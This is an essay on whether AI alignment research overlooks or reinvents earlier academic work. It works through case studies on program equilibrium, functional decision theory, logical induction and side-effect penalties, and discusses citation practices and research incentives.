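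This was reasonable for a quick survey, but it left out the part of alignment where critics most often allege reinvention. Agent foundations is broad as a whole, but many of its questions are narrow, such as how to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement. A specialist in probability and logic could have paired that question with Gaifman's 2004 paper, and someone from decision theory or economics would have noticed other matches. No single reviewer is likely to know all these fields, so covering agent foundations this way would take several posts by different specialists.

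The review inspired one reader to consider a similar comparison between interpretability and three other fields, including program synthesis, in which computers write programs from a description of what they should do. Other readers said they had found papers they hadn't known about. The review thus brought older literature into alignment research, which most of the reviews and surveys described so far did only occasionally.

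### Sorting AI systems by their properties

A reviewer can also avoid disputes about names by describing a system's characteristics. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took this approach in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, an academic workshop paper. They thought safety researchers had concentrated too much on particular kinds of AI, especially agents trained by reward, and wanted to show how other design choices affect safety.

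The first part of their survey collects properties that safety researchers already considered important, such as whether a system can change its own code and whether an operator can interrupt it. The second draws on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), machine learning and safety engineering to list properties that might matter. They sorted these under eight headings, including how a system interacts with its surroundings, what supervision it gets and who can modify it.

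Under interaction, for instance, they first ask whether a system has inputs, outputs, both or neither, and then ask about timing. In most safety research on agents trained by reward, the agent and its environment take turns, as in chess. In the real world, a robot and the people around it can act at any moment, so a proof that assumes turns may not apply. A control engineer can understand that distinction without knowing any alignment terms, and may recognise a problem that their field has already studied.

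However, the survey gives such an engineer few references to follow. The oldest work that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite is from 1995, although they say they drew on the early days of cybernetics, which began in the 1940s. The survey does make one useful connection, noting that engineers have long been interested in adaptive systems that gradually stop working properly and need a reset. It supports this with a 1995 paper on monitoring software as conditions change.

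The survey also twice cites Garrabrant and Demski's Alignment Forum series on agents that are part of the world they reason about, along with blog posts by other researchers. So this academic survey did more to introduce readers to agent foundations than *Alignment Gaps*, even though the latter was written for forum readers.

### Systematic reviews and their rules

In a systematic review, researchers choose their search terms and reasons for exclusion in advance and report both, so that others can repeat the search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic publications on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained both a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and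 following citations. After reading titles and abstracts, and then the full text of those that remained, they kept 383 papers, about 14 per cent of the total.

They wanted to show that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology safe, and they compared it with control theory, reliability engineering and aviation safety. But they excluded any paper that wasn't mainly about AI, or whose authors didn't express a clear need for safe AI. Either rule would have excluded the hypothetical 1974 theorem about inspecting machines. Their comparisons are therefore between whole fields. An AI researcher can learn from them that control engineers have studied similar problems, but would still have to find the particular theorem.

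The database search would probably have missed one precedent, Prakken's 2006 review, because its abstract mentions artificial intelligence but has no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Following citations might have helped, since the 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues was one of the 11 starting points. But that paper cited no argumentation research, so following its references for the systematic review five years later would not have led to Prakken's work.

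The rules also excluded nearly all forum work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and say a comprehensive review would analyse both. As with Larks's early preference for papers, the exclusion affects agent foundations most. The most common of the review's eight types of risk is noisy data and outliers, and the least common includes corrigibility and self-modifying agents. This ranking describes peer-reviewed research well, but it doesn't measure how much work alignment researchers as a whole have done on each problem.

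*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a systematic review that starts from a narrower tradition, that of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers looked for work on building safety cases for AI and included only work that explicitly connected the two. Keyword searches are more reliable here because AI researchers adopted the engineers' term. But the review would still exclude a safety case for a railway signalling system, even if it contained an argument that AI researchers could reuse.

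*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a broader survey led from Peking University, and the team has continued to update it. In the February 2024 version, they name four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They divide the field into training systems to be aligned and then checking and governing them. They cite essays by Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra that first reached many readers through the forums, and their companion website collects blog posts as well as papers.

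Ji and colleagues could therefore include influential forum work that a search of academic databases would miss. But their table of contents lists no section on how they chose what to cover. Anyone can rerun Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search to find out why a paper on dialogue games is missing. If the same paper is missing from Ji and colleagues' survey, a reader can't tell whether they considered it irrelevant or didn't know about it.

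## Did the reviews catch known precedents?

One way to test a review is to pick an older result that resembles well-known alignment work and check whether a reader could have learned of it from the review. The four cases below apply this test to the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues, Larks's yearly reviews, Shah's newsletter and the surveys of research agendas. Three of the cases come from agent foundations.

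Four cases can't show how often reviews miss precedents. People had already noticed these resemblances, so the older results are easier to find than most, and nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed. Similarity is also a matter of degree, as the cases show. And a reviewer may know an older paper but leave it out for lack of room.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 point more by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

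Now suppose each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching from it, so the players cooperate at equilibrium even though they play only once.

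Tennenholtz also proved a version for any game with any number of players. The shared program carries out an agreed outcome and punishes anyone who submits a different text. This works for any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit them to.

The matching rule was already twenty years old when Tennenholtz published it. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) credits it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who found it independently. Tennenholtz mentions Howard only in passing, as someone who had discussed "conditional moves". So academics had themselves published the same rule three times.

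LessWrong writers then worked it out again under the name "quining", after the technique that lets a program refer to its own source code. *AI cooperation in practice*, an early forum post, uses the word for any strategy that relies on the two players being the same. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a draft that its author hoped to turn into an academic paper, contains the same rule and almost the same proof as Tennenholtz's paper but doesn't cite it. When a commenter suggested that the general version should hold too, the author replied that this was another of their own results, and that a LessWrong user had shown it to be wrong for more than two players. Tennenholtz had already published a proof for any number of players.

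The correction came in a forum post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*. Its author had searched for earlier work and asked Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician, to do the same, but neither found any because they didn't know the right keywords. The author later came across Tennenholtz's paper and two related ones while looking for something else, and described the experience as a "mini-crisis of faith".

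Several readers recognised the experience of reinventing an existing idea. One had reinvented longevity insurance. Another was always delighted to find that somebody had already had the same idea, and compared it to having "research buddies across time". The practical advice in the thread was to read promising papers for their background sections rather than their results, to at least learn the keywords. The author admitted to usually skipping those sections. One commenter thought that graduate students pick up keywords from the people around them, and that self-taught researchers miss out on this.

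This is a clear case of reinvention, because the post's author said so. But the forum writers had also found something that the author couldn't find in the academic literature. The matching rule is brittle, because two programs that follow it will defect against each other if their texts differ at all, even in a comment. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in mathematical logic.

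Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, showed that they cooperate. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
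2. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true. The programs' proof system can establish this conditional just by examining their code.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself.
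5. Taking S to be "A and B", the system can prove that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof, and they do.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate no matter what, so it misses the higher payoff it would get by defecting against them. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. They defend this design with the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something much worse and didn't, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

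The table shows what each program earns with the payoffs above.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in another language | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The older and newer work therefore use the same game and the same kind of equilibrium, and both aim for programs that cooperate without being exploited. They differ in how a program recognises a partner, and the second column shows how much that difference matters.

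The alignment researchers had corrected their references by the time they published. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the work of Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz in their introduction and explain what their own adds. In a longer version, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the same six people also relate their difficulty in defining a best program to earlier results by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning.

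The summaries then left out these references. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), an account of how the result came about, appeared nine days after the date on the longer paper. It begins in December 2011 and mentions neither Howard nor Tennenholtz. The omission is defensible in a history of who contributed what, since the forum writers hadn't used the older papers. But someone who read only this account would think the whole idea began on LessWrong.

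Everitt and colleagues cite the 2014 conference paper once, in a passage on why agents usually want to keep their goals. One exception they give is an agent that could make deals more easily by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts. They don't mention the Prisoner's Dilemma or programs that read source code. Their reference list has no entry for Howard, McAfee or Tennenholtz, though a reader who looked up the 2014 paper would find all three on its first page.

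Academics who work on these games did notice the connection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a 2025 conference paper, treats Tennenholtz's rule and FairBot as steps in one line of research. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites Howard and McAfee alongside the MIRI work, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld discusses proof-based programs as prior work to his own programs, which simulate each other.

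LaVictoire and colleagues had decided against simulation because two programs that simulate each other would never stop. Oesterheld solves this by having each program occasionally cooperate without simulating anything. If each does so 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

### Functional decision theory and resolute choice

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would most like to learn it had chosen.

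The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

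Evidential decision theory does better here but worse in a different case. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box in the predictor case and smoking in the lesion case. The predictor has a model of how the agent decides, so its prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, whereas the lesion does not.

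Philosophers had defended related ideas for decades. In the 1980s David Gauthier argued that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, and that acting on it is rational even when they would gain more by cheating. In 1990 Edward McClennen argued in his theory of resolute choice that a person can rationally make a plan and then carry it out because they made it, even if a later step looks unattractive when they reach it.

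Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example shows how much these views have in common with functional decision theory. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they are going to pay $1,000 on arrival, which the driver is good at judging. A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay once safely in town, so the driver leaves them behind. A resolute chooser would plan to pay and then pay, and a functional decision theorist would also pay, so the driver rescues both.

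The theories differ when the agent had no chance to plan. Suppose someone first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the boxes. They have no earlier resolution to stick to, so McClennen's theory gives them no clear reason to take one box. Functional decision theory does give them a reason, because it doesn't require a commitment in advance.

Wolfgang Spohn came closer to the method of functional decision theory. In a 2012 article he argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box, because the causal model should include the agent's decision process, which influences both the act and the prediction. But Wei Dai and Yudkowsky had proposed earlier versions of functional decision theory in 2009 and 2010. Spohn's article is therefore a precedent for the 2017 paper but not for the idea behind it. Gauthier's and McClennen's work is old enough to be a precedent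 for both.

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory "an entirely new decision theory", but a page later they name six writers who had explored "ideas reminiscent of" it, including Gauthier and Spohn but not McClennen. The acknowledgement is thin because it doesn't explain what the older theories got right or where they fail, but it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares knew of Gauthier and Spohn when they wrote the paper. MIRI researchers had known of Spohn's article since at least 2015, when *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* listed it in its references.

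Everitt and colleagues neither name nor cite Gauthier, McClennen or Spohn. Their four sentences on decision theory say that both established theories seem to recommend the "wrong" decision in some situations. They write that functional decision theory consolidates years of research and "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of both. Their only source for this is the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, which was then seven months old.

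The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a theory can avoid all its rivals' weaknesses and still have new ones. It also depends on what counts as a weakness. Many causal decision theorists think taking both boxes is correct and that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares report this defence, which they take from James Joyce, and argue against it at length. A reader of the 2018 review wouldn't learn about this dispute or about the open problems Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their own theory. One is that the theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has a general account of how to do this.

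Philosophers soon raised further objections. About seven months after the review, Wolfgang Schwarz suggested that functional decision theory might just be a version of causal decision theory. In 2019 William MacAskill offered a case in which an agent must choose between two boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb, and the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times explains in a note that it put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one. The theory recommends taking the left box, even though the bomb will kill the agent.

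Defenders reply that an agent who would go left almost never meets the bomb, and so saves $100 in nearly every case. MacAskill thought it absurd to choose a painful death to follow a policy that would have worked out well for somebody else. They disagree about whether to judge the policy or the act, which was also the main question about Gauthier's and McClennen's theories. Critics of those theories had asked why anybody should carry out a plan that was no longer useful. A review that named the older theories would have led readers to thirty years of argument about that question.

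Everitt and colleagues couldn't have cited criticisms that didn't exist yet, and "appears" is a fair hedge. Larks had the advantage of writing every year. His 2019 review discussed both Schwarz and MacAskill, so a forum reader could learn that philosophers were interested in the subject. Shah's review of 2018 and 2019 used labels such as "anti FDT", from which readers could at least learn that someone disagreed.

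### Logical induction and betting games

In the forum thread on rediscovered cooperation, one participant listed logical uncertainty among the problems still unsolved. Four years after Slepnev's draft, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution, the market in mathematical statements that Larks described in terms of Arrow-Debreu securities.

In that market, a statement's price is the reasoner's probability for it. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 30 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and since one of them must pay $1, the trader gains 20 cents without knowing what the statement means. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, rules out prices that an efficient trader can exploit, where exploiting them means risking only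 a limited loss for possible gains that have no limit.

Prices depend on what traders do, but traders look at the prices before deciding. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this circular dependence by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader might buy 0.1 shares at 50 cents, do nothing at 60 cents and sell 0.1 shares at 70 cents, so the reasoner sets the price at 60 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would stop them from trading. The reasoner combines all the traders into one and finds a price at which that trader can't profit, which protects it against each of them.

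In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had already rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games of this kind. In their basic game, a forecaster announces prices, a sceptic places bets, and then both learn the outcome. The forecasts are bad if the sceptic can become arbitrarily rich without risking bankruptcy. In 2005, with Akimichi Takemura, they showed that a forecaster can defend against any sceptic whose bets change continuously with the price. For a single yes-or-no event, the argument is the same as in the example above. The forecaster chooses a price at which the sceptic doesn't want to bet, or chooses 0 or 1 if there is no such price.

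The older work contains both the standard for good forecasts and the use of continuity to meet it, but it does not apply them to logic. In the basic game, each bet is settled before the next round, whereas a mathematical reasoner may hold shares in a conjecture for years, or forever, while a slow process of deduction produces theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues had to define exploitation without waiting for every bet to pay out, and they had to set prices for infinitely many related statements against every efficient trader at once. They also proved that their reasoner learns to predict its own beliefs without falling into paradox. These additions are substantial, so it would be wrong to call the result a reinvention of Shafer and Vovk's, which is more fairly described as a precedent for the method.

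Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem of logical omniscience to I. J. Good in 1950, and they credit Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti with the idea of judging beliefs by whether a bookmaker could exploit them. They also credit Ian Hacking with a 1967 attempt to relax that standard for reasoners who can't work everything out, and say their market strongly resembles a 2012 learning algorithm that bets on events. They cite dozens of publications in their survey of related work, but don't name Shafer or Vovk there.

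This doesn't prove that they hadn't heard of them, since they warn that they cite only a small sample of the relevant work. But most of the survey is about uncertainty in logic and mathematics, which Shafer and Vovk's book isn't about. Someone who searched for "logical uncertainty" would have missed the book, just as the forum writers who searched for "quining" missed Tennenholtz's paper.

In their review, Everitt and colleagues cite both versions of the logical induction paper but not Shafer and Vovk. They also omit four older sources that Garrabrant and colleagues had credited in their work on logical induction: Good's 1950 paper, Ramsey, de Finetti and Hacking.

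### Side effects and the First Law of Robotics

A robot asked to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way because nobody told it to avoid the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made such "negative side effects" one of its main research problems. According to the paper, these problems had "received so little study in the past" because side effects are much more likely in complex environments.

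Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had studied the problem in a 1994 conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. They were mostly concerned with software agents, which might free up disk space by deleting files their owner needed. They gave the planning program two kinds of instruction. One, "dont-disturb", rules out any plan that would make a given condition false if it was true at the start. The other, "restore", lets an agent change something as long as it later changes it back, such as by opening a door and then closing it.

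Weld and Etzioni's planner obeys a strict rule, and somebody has to write down what it must not disturb. Later alignment researchers have the same aim, but most of them subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for its overall effect on the world. Suppose a robot earns 10 for going straight through a vase and 8 for going round it. With a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase, the direct route is worth only 5, so the robot goes round. With a penalty of 1, the direct route is worth 9 and the robot breaks the vase. With this method nobody has to think of the vase beforehand, but somebody has to define "overall effect" and set the penalty high enough to protect vases yet low enough that the robot still moves.

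Weld and Etzioni's work is a precedent for the problem but only partly for the solutions. It would still have been useful to later researchers, because they had already considered how to define harm and what an agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its instructions.

Some alignment researchers connected side effects to older AI research. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites the 1969 paper in which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact in the world. The frame problem resembles the difficulty of telling a robot what to leave alone.

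Everitt and colleagues cover side effects in two paragraphs, but their references for the problem begin with a 2009 post by Yudkowsky, and they do not cite Weld and Etzioni. They describe penalties for impact and a method called quantilization, which avoids pushing a goal to extremes, and conclude that how to measure impact "remains a major open question". Shah's 2018–19 review also covers impact penalties, but none of its links is marked with a year before 2015.

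### The results

The table summarizes the four cases. "No" means the older work is missing from the reference list or falls outside the years the links cover. "Open" means it is uncertain whether there is a link. This applies mainly to the longer series, since Larks could have mentioned an older paper in passing in any of the six long reviews.

| Older work | Alignment version | Did the alignment paper cite it? | Everitt and colleagues | Larks | Shah's 2018–19 review | Agenda surveys |
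|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, McAfee, Tennenholtz | FairBot and PrudentBot | Yes | No | Open | No | Open |
| Gauthier, McClennen, Spohn | Functional decision theory | Gauthier and Spohn, yes; McClennen, open | No | Partly, through later critics | No | Open |
| Shafer and Vovk | Logical induction | Not in its survey of related work | No | Open | No | Open |
| Weld and Etzioni | Penalties for side effects | Open | No | Open | No | Open |

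It is unclear whether individual issues of Shah's newsletter link to Tennenholtz's paper, for the same reason as with Larks's reviews. Among the agenda surveys, the 2025 edition is probably the most likely to lead readers to it, because its entry on aligning multiple AIs mentions computational game theory. A reader who searched for that term could find the paper, but the edition is unlikely to include the paper itself because it covers only one year of work.

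Everitt and colleagues included none of the four links to earlier work. Judging them on this is a little unfair, because they had the whole field to cover and did point readers to older economics elsewhere, through Goodhart's law and principal-agent problems. But in two of the cases, a single clause such as "building on Howard and Tennenholtz" would have been enough, because the alignment researchers had already identified the precedents themselves.

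The four cases also involve different failures. The forum writers reinvented the matching rule, learned that they had, and cited the older papers when they published, but the summaries then omitted those papers. For functional decision theory, the 2017 paper acknowledged at least two of the philosophers and the 2018 review acknowledged none. Logical induction uses the same method as an older theory, which its survey of related work omits, but no admission like Slepnev's shows whether its inventors knew of that theory. For side effects, the evidence shows that the problem had been treated before and that two reviewers omitted the earlier work, but not that anyone reinvented it.

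Only the matching rule is a proven reinvention. The forum writers had discovered and corrected it by 2014, two years before Larks published his first review.

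## Whether missing summaries were the cause

The forum writers who reinvented the matching rule had looked for earlier work but didn't find it because they didn't know the game theorists' keywords. A review that gave both sets of terms could have helped them, so a missing summary was probably part of the cause. Anyone who proposes literature reviews as a general remedy for reinvention assumes that most cases are like this one. But researchers may also overlook earlier work because their problem gives them little to build on, because nobody rewards them for reading, or because they think the work isn't worth their time, and better summaries would do little about those causes.

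### Clinical trials that had a review to cite

Medicine is a good place to test whether missing summaries cause reinvention, because medical researchers have written thousands of systematic reviews. People planning a trial have strong reasons to read them, since an unnecessary trial wastes money and may give patients a treatment that doctors already know is worse.

*A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of the same treatment. These covered 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. For each trial, Robinson and Goodman calculated what percentage of the trials that preceded it by more than a year it cited. The median was 21 per cent. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23 per cent cited none of them and another 23 per cent cited one. The median number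 cited was two, regardless of how many were available.

These figures may be a little unfair. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, remarked that people who write meta-analyses try to include everything, but people who run trials may not share that aim. Trial authors can also reasonably cite one review instead of twenty trials. Robinson and Goodman themselves warned that researchers might have used earlier trials in their planning without citing them. However, *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials*, an analysis of published plans for trials, found that only 41 per cent of them cited a review or trial that had informed the design.

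Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption more directly in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*. They chose 4,003 trials for which a relevant review had been available for at least two years from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical treatments. Even so, 43 per cent of the trial reports cited no systematic review, from Cochrane or anyone else. The share that did cite one rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007–08 to 71.8 per cent in 2020–21.

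Only 31 per cent cited a Cochrane review. Jia and colleagues suggested making all Cochrane reviews free to read, and adding "systematic review" to their titles to make them easier to find in general medical databases. So some of these researchers may have wanted a summary and missed it. Reviewers can miss one another's work too. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent*, a review of such studies, reports that 7 of 52 meta-analyses in leading medical journals failed to cite a recent meta-analysis.

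Doctors studying the same drug for the same disease mostly use the same words, so they should find earlier work much more easily than a forum writer who knows the term "quining" but needs to search for "program equilibrium". If many doctors still don't cite a review, alignment researchers would probably do no better. But a second trial of a drug is often worth running, so a missing citation in medicine is weaker evidence of wasted work than a second proof of the same theorem. The medical figures show that researchers often leave good summaries uncited, but they don't measure how much alignment research repeats older work.

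### Whether alignment researchers can build on one another

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, he wrote, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer with a promising idea pursued a new direction. He thought that none of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy did much to speed up the others. He had tried several ways of getting capable people to lead research in the same direction, but none had worked.

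Soares didn't think anyone was doing anything particularly wrong. There are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that can guide them to a plausible one, and those people's intuitions differ. In his deliberately crude model, every approach would succeed after 30 years of work, so a second researcher who starts on a different approach doesn't bring the solution any closer.

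One commenter pointed out that the result depends on treating the 30 years as fixed. If each approach instead has a constant chance of succeeding each year and takes 30 years on average, five independent researchers would get their first success after six years on average, as fast as if they had worked together perfectly. Another commenter accepted this but thought Soares still had a point if every approach needs some minimum time. If each needs ten years of groundwork and then another 20 on average, five researchers would wait about 14 years for the first success.

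If Soares is right, a better newsletter wouldn't make Christiano's results useful to Kosoy. But Soares's argument doesn't explain reinvention very well. People working from different intuitions should seldom reach the same result, yet McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz and several LessWrong users all came up with the matching rule. A researcher with an original intuition can also use old results, as Garrabrant and colleagues did when they built on Ramsey and de Finetti.

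Soares's readers also saw value in summaries, which let newcomers read about earlier attempts instead of investigating every obvious idea from scratch. One commenter wondered what an elementary textbook by all the leading researchers would contain, and thought it would be a bad sign if their insights didn't build on one another at all.

### What journals and forums reward

Another reply to Soares partly blamed incentives. The commenter wrote that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while people on LessWrong enjoy inventing their own formal methods and get more karma (a score based on readers' votes) for doing so. The commenter thought alignment researchers would have understood predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes the brain as constantly predicting what it will sense.

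The commenter offered no evidence for the lost years or for the claim about karma, although someone could check the karma claim by comparing the scores of posts with and without academic references. The claim about journals looks too strong. Medical journals published hundreds of trials that cited none of their predecessors, even though editors and referees could have insisted on those citations. Referees can also discourage connections to other work, which is how Larks explained why a paper about mesa-optimisers didn't use the word "mesa".

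Celia Ford described similar incentives in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025 by Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder also funds much of AI safety research. Ford quotes a forum post by David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who had asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

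Krueger asked about publishing, but the answers are also relevant to reading. People who already work with everyone they want to talk to have little reason to read anyone else's work, however good the summary.

Ford also reports a complaint from some researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic venues and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Both groups study language models, so the earlier work should be much easier for newcomers to find than a 2004 paper on game theory. If the complaint is fair, they more likely miss this work out of habit than because of differences in vocabulary. But Ford doesn't name a reinvented method, so readers can't judge how closely the new methods resemble the old ones.

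Several readers objected in the comments at Transformer. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because organisations that train AI safety researchers now recruit well beyond the rationalist and effective altruist communities. This reader also doubted that academia would prove less insular in a fair comparison. Another countered that most participants in MATS, a large training programme, publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants as part of an effort to involve academics, but could fund only half the projects it wanted to.

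The objections are good evidence that more people now belong to both communities. The evidence is weaker for agent foundations, which is a poor fit for the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers can also publish at those conferences without citing anything more than five years old.

### Whether academic work is worth reading

Some alignment researchers ignore academic work because they doubt it will help. Gavin Leech, who later started the Shallow Review, challenged this view in 2020 by estimating how much academics were contributing to AI safety without necessarily intending to.

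He began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at between 84,000 and 103,000. Some of them work on the safety of current systems. Many more work on making systems more capable, but part of that work also makes them safer. For example, a system that fails when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and more dangerous. Only some of this short-term safety work will help with AGI, so Leech calculated the relevant share as:

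(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research on capabilities, S is the share on short-term safety, CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term.

To illustrate the estimate with invented inputs, suppose C is 90 per cent, S and CS are both 5 per cent, and SL is 10 per cent. The relevant share is then 0.45 per cent plus 0.5 per cent, or 855 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that such work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of 171 researchers. That is more than the 94 people he had counted posting on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, only 37 of whom were full-time as far as he knew.

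Leech concluded that the academic contribution was probably at least of the same order as that of the effective altruism community, in which he included groups such as MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. He was confident that the contribution was notable, but not in the particular numbers. The estimate depends heavily on SL, which appears in both halves of the formula, so it falls to zero if work on current systems doesn't help with AGI.

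Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Leech's view roughly a 30 per cent chance of being about right. He thought alignment needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would seldom help with the core problems. He guessed that the community did about 70 per cent of the valuable work. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, followed by two community contributions from the previous year alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across. Another commenter couldn't say whether ignorance of the risks from AI made a researcher's relevant work 10 or 98 per cent less useful.

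Both sides were arguing about what academics contribute now and how much more to expect from them. Shlegeris may well be right that people who don't worry about AGI will seldom choose the most useful questions. But their motives don't affect the usefulness of results that already exist. Tennenholtz's theorem would be just as useful to an alignment researcher if Tennenholtz had never thought about AI catastrophe. Scepticism about academia is therefore a poor reason not to search the literature, though it could still cause reinvention, since someone who expects to find nothing won't search for long.

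### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on LessWrong

Forum readers have sometimes had plenty of summaries of an academic idea and still, according to its inventor, failed to use it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour, which gives it a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

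About a decade later, Hadfield-Menell criticised LessWrong on Twitter over five days, arguing at length with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Hadfield-Menell said he had meant CIRL as a language for describing alignment problems precisely and comparing ideas about them. In his view, people from LessWrong had treated it as a proposed solution and spent more time attacking that reading than trying to understand his. He would have preferred them to accept that uncertainty about goals wasn't enough and then work on it. Instead, he said, alignment research had "shockingly little connection" to the existing theory of how to act well when you can't observe everything that matters.

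He expected that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have a similar experience. His other example was an economist who had posted a paper on alignment there. Readers kept objecting that the assumptions were false and, he said, never considered what would follow if they were true. As far as he knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. He wouldn't identify the economist, so Habryka couldn't check the story and doubted it was representative.

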